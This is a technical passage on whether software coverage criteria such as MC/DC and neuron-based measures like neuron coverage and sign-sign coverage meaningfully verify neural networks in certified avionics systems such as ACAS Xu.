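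For each system, they seeded up to 250 faults, one at a time. A program called a model checker then searched the code for inputs that would satisfy each MC/DC obligation. After removing redundant tests, they compared the remaining tests with random tests of the same total length. They also tried a stricter criterion, observable MC/DC, under which a condition's effect has to reach something the tester can see, such as an output. The table gives the median percentage of faults found when the tester checks only the outputs.

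| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal length | Tests generated for observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Display manager, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 |
| Display manager, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 |
| Spacecraft docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 |
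| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 |

On all four avionics systems, tests generated to achieve MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests. The main reason is masking, in which a later line of code cancels a condition's effect before it reaches an output. The model checker doesn't prevent this, because it stops once it finds an input for which the condition changes its own decision. When the researchers could check every internal variable, the MC/DC tests for the first part of the display manager found 88.6 per cent of the faults instead of 18.6 per cent. The same weakness appeared when a programmer split the wheels-up warning over two lines.

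On the other three systems, the generated tests did much better than random ones. Random inputs seldom reached the deeper parts of these programs, which gives an advantage to a tool that searches for unexecuted code. Of the three, random inputs did best on the alarm system, and even there they satisfied only about 70 per cent of the decision coverage obligations.

The traditional defence of MC/DC is that it was meant to check tests written from requirements, rather than to generate tests. According to RTCA's companion document, if a coverage gap calls for more tests, testers must write those from requirements too. Gay and colleagues note that Chilenski and Miller's original paper also recommended coverage as a supplement to other testing. Gay and colleagues' data give this some support. When they used MC/DC to choose among randomly generated tests, the chosen tests found between 1 and 7 per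 cent more faults on the avionics systems than random tests of equal length, although on one system the difference could have been chance. The benefit was small, and random tests are a poor substitute for tests that an engineer writes from a requirement.

Gay and colleagues reply that once a standard makes a measure compulsory, some testers will inevitably generate tests to satisfy it, and companies already sell tools for doing so. The solar paddles on the HETE-2 satellite are an example of how this could hide an error. A test generator working from the code would have found a comparison with 1 and set the variable to 1. The program would then have chosen the matrix for deployed paddles, the test would have passed, and the coverage gap would have closed with the error still in place. Dupuy and Leveson found the error because they had to ask why a satellite with its paddles out never satisfied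 a condition called "paddles deployed".

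## Applying the existing criteria to a network's code

The most literal way to apply DO-178C to a neural network is to measure coverage of its inference code, which is an ordinary program. The team writes tests from the requirements, runs them with a coverage tool attached, and looks for code that they missed. For the hidden layers of a ReLU network, the code amounts to this:

```
for each hidden layer
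    for each unit in the layer
        sum := the unit's bias
        for each value from the layer before
            sum := sum + weight * value
        if sum < 0 then sum := 0
        the unit's output := sum
```

The output layer works the same way but without the "if" line. Every run enters and leaves each loop, so each loop's decision is both true and false during every run. The only other decision is "sum < 0", which implements the ReLU. It has a single condition, so even MC/DC only requires it to be true at least once and false at least once.

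### One test is usually enough

The toy network of Katz and colleagues has two hidden units, and an input of 3 gives them sums of 3 and −3. The decision is false for the first unit and true for the second, so this one test achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. An input of 0 would not, because both sums would be 0. In a network with hundreds of hidden units, almost any input will turn some on and leave others off.

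The code around the network may need another test or two, but the total remains tiny. The ACAS Xu software, for example, has to pick the advisory with the lowest score, and a condition such as "if this score < lowest so far" is never true when the first advisory has the lowest score. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, say that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage, because every input exercises all the units to some degree. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input covered all of a network's code.

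Full coverage of the code establishes little about the network. The same routine runs all 45 ACAS Xu networks, so a single test can cover it completely while the program never reads the other 44 sets of weights, about 585,000 numbers. An untrained network with random weights would get full coverage just as easily. In slides from 2023, Cofer says that coverage of a network therefore can't detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

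### The result depends on how the programmer writes the code

A programmer who wants a faster program may unroll the loops, which means writing out the steps for each unit separately:

```
sum_1 := bias_1 + w_1_1 * x_1 + ... + w_1_5 * x_5
if sum_1 < 0 then sum_1 := 0
sum_2 := bias_2 + w_2_1 * x_1 + ... + w_2_5 * x_5
if sum_2 < 0 then sum_2 := 0
```

and so on, for all 300 hidden units of an ACAS Xu network. Each unit now has its own decision, and the tests have to turn each unit on at least once and off at least once. Another programmer might go the other way and write "output := max(0, sum)", which many processors can carry out without branching at all. The three programs compute the same function.

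| How one ACAS Xu network's code handles the ReLU | ReLU decisions | Outcomes to cover |
|---|---|---|
| A "max" operation | 0 | 0 |
| One "if" inside the loops | 1 | 2 |
| A separate "if" for each unit | 300 | 600 |

The number of decisions in a network's code may depend on the compiler rather than the programmer. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes between the two editions, explains that applicants may measure structural coverage on the source code or on the object code compiled from it. The two measurements can differ because compilers can unroll loops and remove branches. At Level A, the applicant must also analyse the code that the compiler and similar tools generate, and verify any that doesn't trace directly to the source. This protects against compiler mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether a network has one decision or 300.

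Path coverage, which DO-178C does not require, would need a test for every route through the program. The route depends on which units are on and which are off for a given input, and this combination is called an activation pattern. One ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, activation patterns. Writing the code as a loop doesn't reduce this number, because the program still passes through the "if" 300 times.

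The true number is much lower, because most of these patterns can't occur. The network has only five inputs, and each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in that five-dimensional input space. Fifty such boundaries can divide the space into at most about 2.4 million regions. The first layer is linear within each region, so the second layer can divide each one into at most about 2.4 million smaller regions. Repeating this for all six layers gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns, which is still far too many to test.

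*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) argues that MC/DC is either trivial or nearly impossible for a network, depending on its activation function. A smooth function contains no "if", so one test is enough. Each ReLU unit contains an "if", so the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) makes the same argument, with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, as the trivial case and ReLU as the intractable one.

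MC/DC considers each decision separately. Even in unrolled code, every ReLU decision has only one condition, so the number of outcomes to cover grows in proportion to the number of units. A network with 300 ReLU units has 600 outcomes, which is manageable, although finding an input that switches a particular unit in a later layer, such as the sixth, may take some work. The number grows exponentially only if testers have to cover combinations of outcomes, as in path coverage.

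The difference between tanh and ReLU is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the rule. Designers choose between them for reasons unrelated to certification. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, earlier work on compressing the ACAS X tables had tried only ReLU, which left open whether another function would give a smaller system. If a designer switched to tanh to save memory, the 300 decisions in the unrolled code would disappear, but the network would be no easier to understand.

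One advantage of unrolled code is that it can produce a coverage gap. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the "dying ReLU" problem, in which a unit's sum is consistently negative during training, so the unit stops learning and always outputs zero. In looped code, a coverage tool would miss such a unit because other units make the shared decision both true and false. In unrolled code, the tool would report that, for example, "sum_217 < 0" was never false, but it is difficult to know what to do with that report.

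### Treating the weights as data

A defender of the existing rules could reply that coverage of the code measures the wrong thing. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, consider a network's parameters at least as important as the code that processes them. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes dividing a network's source code into the inference architecture, which people write, and the weight values, which training generates. If the weights are data, DO-178C's rules for data should apply to them.

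A parameter data item, a term the standard introduced in its 2011 edition, is a set of values, such as a configuration table, that influences what a program does without changing the program. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, gives examples in *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), which is informational and not official policy. One is a table of corrections for a pressure sensor in an engine controller with Level A software. The manufacturer calibrates each sensor at the factory and loads a table of its corrections for different temperatures and pressures. Sensor errors can make the engine flame out, so the table matters as much as the code. Other items record an engine's thrust rating or which optional equipment an aircraft has.

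Three rules apply to these items. First, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the high-level requirements must specify the item's structure, the attributes of each element and, "when applicable", each element's value. Second, at Levels A to D, the team must show that the file contains only what the requirements define, and that each element has the correct value and is consistent with the others. Third, at Levels A to C, verification must cover every element. Another paper from the Forum, *FTP1034* (2022), calls this last objective "in some sense" equivalent to structural coverage of code.

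The standard already has a kind of coverage for data, but its second rule is hard to apply to a network because a single weight has no correct value. Reversing the signs of all four weights in the toy network swaps the roles of its two hidden units, and the output still equals the input. Doubling the first unit's input weight and halving its output weight also leaves the network's output unchanged. A reviewer who checked each weight against the original would find four errors in the first case and two in the second, although both networks work correctly.

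An entry in the engine controller's table, by contrast, gives the correction for a certain temperature and pressure, and a technician can check it against a reference instrument. The original ACAS Xu table is enormous, but each entry is the score of one advisory in one encounter, which a second team could also check by recomputing it independently. The rules on parameter data fit this table fairly well, but they stop fitting when engineers compress the same information into a network.

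The third rule is easier to apply but achieves less. The Forum lets applicants plan how they will cover every element, and suggests that they could record which tests verify which element. For the network, this record would have 13,305 rows, and they would be almost identical because nearly every test uses nearly every weight. The exceptions are weights that multiply the output of a unit that is off. These contribute nothing to that test, whatever their values, so a careful applicant would want each unit on in at least one test, which is half of what the unrolled code required.

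An applicant could try to satisfy the second rule by writing all 13,305 values into the requirements. Checking the file against them would be simple and would catch a corrupted or outdated copy. But both sets of values would come from the same training run, so the check would pass no matter how badly the training had gone.

Dmitriev and colleagues decided against treating weights as parameter data for a different reason. They cite DO-178C's requirement that the team verify "all behavior" of the program that results from the contents of the file. They consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network.

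The remaining option is to fix the weights and verify them together with the program. The guide to the 2011 changes explains that the special rules are for data that someone modifies without verifying the program again, so they needn't apply here. The weights would then be constants inside the program, and coverage analysis would again measure only the inference code, which one test can cover.

### The runway sign classifier

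In their gap analysis for Level D, Dmitriev and colleagues treat training as part of system design, which happens before the software work begins. The software team receives the trained network as a finished design that takes the place of low-level requirements, and writes code to implement it. Dmitriev and colleagues borrowed this arrangement from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development.

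Two coverage problems follow. DO-178C requires tests to cover the low-level requirements, but nobody can measure that coverage when the requirements are a file of weights. It also requires tests to cover the code, which is easy to achieve but, according to Dmitriev and colleagues, "not representative" of a network. Neither objective applies at Level D, so the network can comply with the standard at that level. Both problems remain unsolved, and Dmitriev and colleagues say that developers need other activities to look for unintended functions.

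They then tried the approach on a hypothetical product. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a network that finds airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. They consider three uses for it. A version that reads signs out to the pilot would be Level D, one that brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign would be Level C, and one that steers an aircraft without a pilot would be Level B or A.

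For the Level D version, they trained and tested the network on 500 images from a flight simulator, plus about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. They sorted the test images into folders by requirement so that reviewers could confirm each requirement had tests. Some images showed abnormal conditions, such as poor visibility or objects that had writing on them but were not signs. The network had to achieve an average precision above 95 per cent, and the final network exceeded 99 per cent.

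Early versions did worse on the test images, most often because there were too few training images for some condition or because the simulator set-up had put the box marking the sign's correct position in slightly the wrong place. Both faults were in the data, so coverage of the inference code would not have revealed them. The team found them by testing against requirements and investigating the failures.

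Statement coverage becomes compulsory at Level C. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, addressed this requirement by changing the architecture. They added a second network of a different design, which another person built in another programming language and trained on images from another simulator. A monitor compares the two outputs and marks the result invalid if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if the overlap between their boxes is less than 32 per cent of the total area the two boxes cover. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. Each network then needs to meet only Level D, while the team claims Level C for the system as a whole.

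Of the 23 objectives they analysed for Level C, they met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the network models instead of the final code. They used the architecture to justify the other 5, including statement coverage. They didn't measure statement coverage, although a few images would probably have been enough to reach a high figure. Leaving it unmeasured seems more honest, since a high figure would have satisfied the objective without serving its purpose.

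Whether two networks can replace the missing evidence depends on how often both make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs often failed together, is a reason for caution. Fog or low light could easily make a sign hard for both networks to see, and if both miss it, the monitor detects no disagreement. The team supports its claim of dissimilarity with the distribution of overlaps between the two networks' boxes. This shows that the networks place their boxes differently, but it doesn't measure how often they make the same mistake.

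### What coverage of the inference code can still find

Coverage of the inference code is still useful. Suppose a programmer adds a line to prevent overflow that replaces any sum above 10,000 with 10,000. The line isn't in the requirements and no test triggers it, but in some rare encounter it could change the advisory. A coverage tool would flag this line, just as it flagged the one that silenced the wheels-up warning. It would also flag the tanh branch in a general-purpose library that the team uses only for ReLU networks, and the team could then remove the branch or show that it can't run.

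Coverage is more useful for the ordinary code around a network, which has more decisions. In ACAS Xu, this includes the code that selects one of the 45 networks and the few lines of geometry that stop an alert from ending too early. Measuring MC/DC on those lines would show whether any test had caused the 4,000-foot rule to change an advisory.

Coverage will miss other faults in the inference code that ordinary testing will catch. For example, if the inner loop stops one value short, each unit ignores one of its inputs, but a single test still covers every line. The team can find this fault through back-to-back testing, which runs the same inputs through the flight software and the original trained network and compares the results. This testing is useful because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, developers train networks with tools and languages that may not suit an aircraft's computers,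 and moving a network between environments can introduce subtle differences.

The five conditions for an informative gap hold about as well for the inference code as for any other program. The code's requirement is an exact formula, and a tester can work out the right answer without looking at the code. But the weights are fixed inputs to the formula, so a program that passes every test of this kind faithfully computes the network, including any errors the network has learned.

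For the weights, the first two conditions fail. Looped code has no separable elements that correspond to parts of the network's behaviour, since every input runs the same few lines. Unrolling the code partly repairs the first condition by supplying 300 elements that tests can miss, but it doesn't help with the second, traceable meaning. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka observe that a condition in ordinary code describes a situation its author had in mind, whereas developers can't impose a meaning on a unit and can only try to work one out afterwards. Jahn (2025), in slides on the standard that SAE and EUROCAE are drafting for machine learning, likewise describes the low-level design of a trained model as not directly traceable to functional needs. An engineer who learns that unit 217 never switched on can look up its 50 weights and its bias, but can't tell from them what the unit is for or whether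 any requirement calls for a test that would switch it on.

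## Coverage criteria defined on neurons

Coverage of a network's inference code depends on how the programmer writes the code. Researchers have avoided this problem by defining coverage on the network's units, usually called neurons, so that the result depends only on the network and the tests.

### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed the first such measure. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test has activated above a threshold. For a set of units N and a set of tests T, it is

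NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of unit n on input x, t is the threshold, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. In the toy network of Katz and colleagues, with t = 0, an input of 3 switches on one of the two hidden units and gives 50 per cent. Adding an input of −3 gives 100 per cent.

Neuron coverage is modelled on statement coverage. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later layers, much as a statement that never runs has no influence on a program's result. Pei and colleagues ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. They counted a neuron as covered if its output, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeded 0.75. The inputs covered 100 per cent of the code for every network, but only 0.3 to 33 per cent of the neurons.

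They also checked that the measure reflects variety in the tests. In a network of 268 units that reads handwritten digits, each image activated about 84 units. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active units on average, and two images of different digits shared 46.

To illustrate the need for coverage, Pei and colleagues describe a network that tells cars from faces, in which one unit responds to noses and another to the colour red. Ordinary photographs rarely show a red nose, so testers might never discover that the network mistakes a clown for a car. But neuron coverage wouldn't reveal this gap either, because a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would cover both units without testing a clown's face.

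### Criteria based on a unit's normal range

In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) found a more basic problem. They measured neuron coverage on ordinary test images, then added adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. The coverage hardly changed, even though the networks failed on the added images.

They blamed the threshold, because one unit's outputs may always be large and another's always small, so comparing both with the same threshold reveals little about either. The scaling made this worse. It used the highest and lowest outputs in the layer for each image separately, so a scaled output of 0.3 could correspond to different original outputs on different images.

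One approach is to run the training data through the network, record the lowest and highest output of each unit, lowₙ and highₙ, and then define several coverage criteria from these values.

k-multisection coverage divides each unit's range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = (total number of sections reached, over all units) / (k × |N|).

Suppose a unit's outputs in training ran from 0 to 10, and k is 5. Tests that produce outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, so the unit scores 40 per cent. Under neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, the first test alone would have covered the unit.

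This still ignores values outside the training range, where the network's behaviour may be least reliable. Boundary coverage counts the units that some test has pushed above highₙ or below lowₙ:

NBC(T) = (|Upper(T)| + |Lower(T)|) / (2 × |N|).

For a ReLU unit, half of this is often impossible. If the unit was off for any training input, lowₙ is zero, and its output can't go lower. Strong-activation coverage keeps only the upper half:

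SNAC(T) = |Upper(T)| / |N|.

These criteria compare each unit with its own history. Top-k coverage compares it with its neighbours, and is the share of units that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test:

TKNC(T) = |{n ∈ N : n is among the top k in its layer for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

A related measure, top-k patterns, counts how many different combinations of most-active units the tests have produced across all the layers.

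Ma and colleagues tested the criteria on networks for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and on two much larger image classifiers. In one 148-unit digit network, adding adversarial examples raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7 to 52.3 per cent, boundary coverage from 9.1 to 16.2 per cent, strong-activation coverage from 13.5 to 27.7 per cent, and top-1 coverage from 62.2 to 66.2 per cent.

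These increases are hard to interpret because adding the adversarial examples also doubled the number of images to 20,000. Each test can reach only one section per unit, so, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out, almost all single tests have the same k-multisection coverage. Filling a unit's 10,000 sections takes at least 10,000 tests. Even if the unit's outputs were spread evenly over its range, 10,000 random tests would fill only about 63 per cent of its sections. A fairer comparison would have added 10,000 ordinary images.

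*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Ma and colleagues developed no algorithm for generating tests to meet their criteria and used existing attack methods instead. Their experiment showed that images known to fool a network raise coverage, but not that trying to raise coverage will find images that fool the network.

### Sign-sign coverage

All these criteria apply to units one at a time or within a layer, and ignore how a unit in one layer affects a unit in the next. To capture these causal relations, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, modelled their criteria on MC/DC. They argue that neuron coverage is too weak, since a few inputs can reach 100 per cent, and that covering every activation pattern is computationally intractable. Their criteria are meant to fall between these two in strictness.

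They treat each unit as a decision, and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. A unit's sign is positive if the unit is on and negative if it is off. (They define the criteria for groups of units, but the version for single units is closest to MC/DC.) Two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair, consisting of unit i in one layer and unit j in the next, if between the two tests

- unit i changes sign,
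- every other unit in i's layer keeps its sign, and
- unit j changes sign.

The coverage of a set of tests is the number of pairs covered divided by the number of pairs in the network.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer computes u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = x₂ and applies ReLU to get h₁ and h₂. A unit in the next layer computes v = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. The two pairs to cover are u₁ with v and u₂ with v.

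| Input | u₁ | u₂ | h₁ | h₂ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Between the first and second inputs, u₁ and v change sign while u₂ stays negative, which covers the first pair. Between the first and third inputs, u₂ and v change sign while u₁ stays positive, which covers the second pair. Two conditions are covered with three tests, the same n + 1 as for MC/DC, where n is the number of conditions. The three tests correspond to those that would achieve MC/DC for the Boolean decision "A and not B", where A is "u₁ is on" and B is "u₂ is on".

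But the network doesn't compute "A and not B". The inputs (1, 1) and (3, 1) have the same signs in the first layer and opposite signs at v. This can't happen in Boolean code, because the values of the conditions determine the outcome of the decision. Here v is positive whenever h₁ exceeds h₂ by more than 0.5, and the signs alone don't determine whether it does.

So the third of the five conditions for an informative gap, uniform behaviour within an element, fails. One test of a row in a Boolean truth table settles the result for that row. But when both first-layer units are on, v is positive for some inputs and negative for others, so one test doesn't settle the result for the rest. The same is true when only u₁ is on, since an input of (0.3, −1) gives v = −0.2.

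The three covering tests can't detect a wrong bias either, because any value between −1 and 0 would give the same signs as −0.5 on all three. MC/DC has the same weakness with numerical comparisons, but there the tester can take the threshold from the requirement and test on either side of it. Every hidden unit in a ReLU network makes such a comparison, and no requirement specifies the threshold.

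### Whether sign-sign coverage shows an independent effect

The failure also weakens the claim about causal relations. Unique-cause MC/DC holds every other condition fixed, whereas sign-sign coverage fixes only the signs of the other units. Their values can still change and affect the result.

In the example network, going from (0.2, −1) to (3, 1) switches u₂ on, leaves u₁ on, and raises v from −0.3 to 1.5, so the pair of u₂ and v counts as covered. But u₂ has a weight of −1, so switching it on lowers v by 1. The rise of 2.8 in u₁, which is supposed to be held fixed, makes v positive.

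The same thing happens in the first example that Sun and colleagues give of sign-sign coverage. The condition unit's output falls from 0.4 to 0, and the decision unit's sum falls from 0.8 to −14. The condition unit accounts for only 0.8 of that fall, which alone would have brought the sum to exactly 0, and their definition counts 0 as positive. The other 14 comes from a neighbouring unit whose output rose from 0 to 2, which their definition does not count as a change of sign. The tests cover the pair even though the condition unit did not cause the decision unit's change of sign.

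A tester can reduce this problem by choosing two inputs that are very close together, so that the values of the other units can change only slightly, but the definition doesn't require this.

### Three further criteria for changes in value

Sun and colleagues recognise that a decision unit can change sign when no unit below it does, so they add three criteria for changes in value. The tester supplies a function g that defines what counts as a significant change, such as a doubling. For each criterion, the last column gives a pair of inputs that would meet it in the example network.

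| Criterion | Condition unit | Decision unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Changes sign | (1, −1) and (−1, −1) |
| Value-sign | Keeps its sign, changes value | Changes sign | (1, 1) and (3, 1) |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Keeps its sign, changes value | (3, −1) and (3, 2) |
| Value-value | Keeps its sign, changes value | Keeps its sign, changes value | (3, 1) and (6, 1) |

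In all four, the other units in the condition's layer must keep their signs.

Value-sign coverage addresses the problem with (1, 1) and (3, 1). It requires the tester to find at least one such pair, which shows that v changes sign somewhere while both first-layer units are on. It doesn't show whether the sign changes in the right place.

### Which criteria imply which

Sun and colleagues call criterion A weaker than criterion B if full coverage under B guarantees full coverage under A. In their proofs, they count the inputs and outputs as layers too. The relation between boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage follows from their definitions.

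| Full coverage under | Guarantees full coverage under | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| All activation patterns that can occur | Sign-sign | Some two inputs can cover each pair |
| Sign-sign, or value-sign | Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero | |
| k-multisection | Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero | Each unit was on for some training input |
| Boundary | Strong activation | |
| Sign-value, or value-value | k-multisection and strong activation | The tester chooses g to suit |
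| Value-sign, or value-value | Top-k | The tester chooses g to suit |

A test suite that achieves sign-sign coverage also achieves neuron coverage, because a unit that changes sign between two tests must be on in one of them.

The new criteria include the old ones partly because almost any requirement can be written into g. To recover k-multisection coverage, for example, the tester needs a different g for each section, such as "the unit's output on the second test lies in section 3". These inclusion relations apply only to full coverage, so they don't show which of two sets of tests is better if both fall short.

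### Counting the obligations for ACAS Xu

An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units each. Each of the last five hidden layers forms 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of units with the layer before it, which makes 12,500 pairs in one network and 562,500 in all 45 networks.

| What the tests must cover in one ACAS Xu network | Number |
|---|---|
| Units on at least once (neuron coverage, threshold of zero) | 300 |
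| Outcomes in unrolled code (MC/DC) | 600 |
| Pairs between hidden layers (sign-sign coverage) | 12,500 |
| Activation patterns (upper limit) | about 2 × 10³⁸ |

Judged by the number of pairs to test, Sun and colleagues are right that their criteria are neither trivial nor intractable. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it keeps only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision unit, and found the results comparable. That would leave 2,500 pairs in one ACAS Xu network and 112,500 in all 45.

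These criteria also meet the first of the five conditions, separable elements, which looped inference code did not. Tests can miss a particular unit or pair, and a tool can report which one they missed. But the criteria still fail the second condition, traceable meaning, for both single units and pairs.

Other researchers have tried to capture more of what a layer does. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) argues that neuron coverage and its range-based successors are "fundamentally discretisations" that ignore that a unit's output is continuous. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys later proposals, including covering combinations of units within a layer, clustering a layer's outputs by distance, and tracing paths of units through the network. Dividing the behaviour more finely makes it more uniform within each element, but increases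 the number of elements to cover.

### Generating tests

Random inputs are a very inefficient way to cover pairs, so researchers search for suitable ones. One method uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution to a set of linear constraints. A ReLU network isn't linear, but it becomes linear once the tester fixes which units are on and which are off. For each unit, with u as its sum and h as its output, the constraints are

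u = (weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs) + bias, and
u ≥ 0 and h = u if the unit is on, or u < 0 and h = 0 if it is off.

To cover a pair, the tester starts from an existing input and records its activation pattern. The tester requires the condition and decision units to change sign and the other units in the condition's layer and all earlier layers to keep theirs. The remaining units in later layers are left free. The solver looks for the closest input that meets these constraints. In the example network, if the tester starts from (1, −1) and requires u₁ off, u₂ off and v negative, the solver would return an input such as (−0.001, −1). If no input meets the constraints, the tester can try another starting input, because a different pattern in the earlier layers might work.

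Sun and colleagues report that each solver call took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds on a laptop for digit networks about the size of an ACAS Xu network. At that speed, one call for each of the 562,500 pairs would take less than a week, though many pairs would probably need several calls.

Concolic testing, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic", automates the choice of which existing test to start from. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) run the existing tests and pick the one closest to meeting an uncovered requirement. For sign-sign coverage, this is a test in which a condition unit's sum is near zero and therefore close to changing sign. They then use linear programming to find a new input, check that it is close enough to an image with a known label, add it to the tests, and repeat.

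Linear programming doesn't work for smooth functions such as tanh, and is too slow for very large networks. Gradient search works in both cases but isn't guaranteed to succeed. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input by following the slope of the network's output. In Sun and colleagues' version, if too many other units have changed sign, the program moves the second input closer to the first, and otherwise moves it further away.

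Pei and colleagues also use gradient search, but with several networks trained for the same task. Starting from an image that all of them classify as c, they adjust it to increase

(the other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (one network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the output of a unit not yet covered),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. They stop when the networks disagree, which suggests that at least one is wrong and saves asking a person for the right answer. In one case, a steering network that correctly turned left on a road image turned right, into the guardrail, when the search made the image slightly darker.

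The method found thousands of such disagreements, but coverage may have contributed little to this result. In three trials on digits, Pei and colleagues compared λ₂ = 1 with λ₂ = 0, which switches the coverage term off. With the term on, neuron coverage was only 1 to 1.5 percentage points higher, and the number of disagreements was 10 to 14 per cent lower. The images differed more from their starting points, and Pei and colleagues argue that this variety matters more than a higher count.

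### What the MC/DC family found

Sun and colleagues trained ten digit-recognition networks with three to five hidden layers and 152 to 378 hidden units. Each network was at least 97 per cent accurate. They used linear programming to generate tests for each criterion, then counted how many of the pairs of inputs were adversarial examples. A pair was adversarial if its two images were close together but the network gave them different labels.

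| Criterion | Coverage reached (%) | Adversarial examples among the test pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7 to 100 | 5.8 to 18.9 |
| Value-sign | 99.1 to 100 | 5.0 to 15.8 |
| Sign-value | 98.3 to 100 | 2.4 to 6.7 |
| Value-value | 93.9 to 100 | 4.5 to 21.1 |

Pairs in deeper layers tended to be harder to cover. For value-value coverage, the researchers did not specify how much the condition unit's value had to change, so those figures are weak evidence about particular conditions.

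The researchers used gradient search for larger networks. The published version of their paper, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports that sign-sign coverage exceeded 90 per cent on a network for small colour photographs, and that an average of 84 per cent of the generated tests were adversarial. On VGG-16, a much larger image classifier, they sampled 2,000 pairs of groups of units, and between 10.5 and 14.6 per cent of the tests were adversarial.

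The concolic experiments gave very different results for the same criterion. Only 0.02 per cent of the sign-sign tests on digits were adversarial, and 0.36 per cent of those on colour photographs. Neuron coverage is supposedly the weaker criterion, but 13.9 per cent of its tests on digits were adversarial. That figure fell to 0.5 per cent when the researchers measured closeness by the number of changed pixels instead of the largest change to any pixel. The two papers used different networks and settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the number of adversarial examples depends heavily on how the tester generates inputs and measures distance, and may reveal little about the criterion.

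Adversarial examples are also only one kind of error. As Sun and colleagues say, their criteria do not consider expected outputs, so testers need another way to decide whether a test has passed. Sun and colleagues use the rule that an image very close to a correctly labelled one should get the same label. This is sensible for digits but would be wrong for parts of ACAS Xu, where the correct advisory can change abruptly at 4,000 feet. Testers could check those parts against the original table instead.

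One experiment was meant to show that sign-sign coverage also reflects how much of a network's task the tests exercise. It measured coverage using only images of the digit 0, then added the 1s, the 2s and so on. Images of 0 alone gave more than 90 per cent neuron coverage in all ten networks. Sign-sign coverage started low and rose steadily with each new digit, but even all 10,000 images left most neuron pairs uncovered.

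This is good evidence that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. It is weaker evidence for sign-sign coverage, because each new digit also added about 1,000 images. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that much of the apparent value of coverage in Java programs came from the number of tests, and the same could be true here. Adding another 1,000 images of 0 at each step, instead of a new digit, would have separated the effect of more images from the effect of new digits.

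## Whether neuron coverage finds faults

In Sun and colleagues' experiment with the ten digits, coverage rose as the tests became more varied, but the number of tests rose too. Several later studies kept the number of tests fixed or compared many criteria on the same networks. Their results bear on three claims that papers on the subject often run together:

- test sets with higher coverage find more faults;
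- networks tested to higher coverage are more robust, meaning that a small change to an input is less likely to change the answer;
- test sets with higher coverage are more diverse.

Evidence that tests find wrong answers, that they are diverse, or that they make the network more robust is not evidence for the other two. For example, a thousand slightly different copies of one adversarial image would produce a thousand wrong answers, but they would not be a diverse test set, and finding them would not make the network more robust.

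### Where the wrong answers are

A coverage criterion divides a network's possible inputs into cells. For example, one cell might contain all the inputs that put a certain unit's output in the third section of its range. Testing inputs from new cells is a good way to look for errors if the errors are concentrated in a few cells, as they are in a program with one faulty branch.

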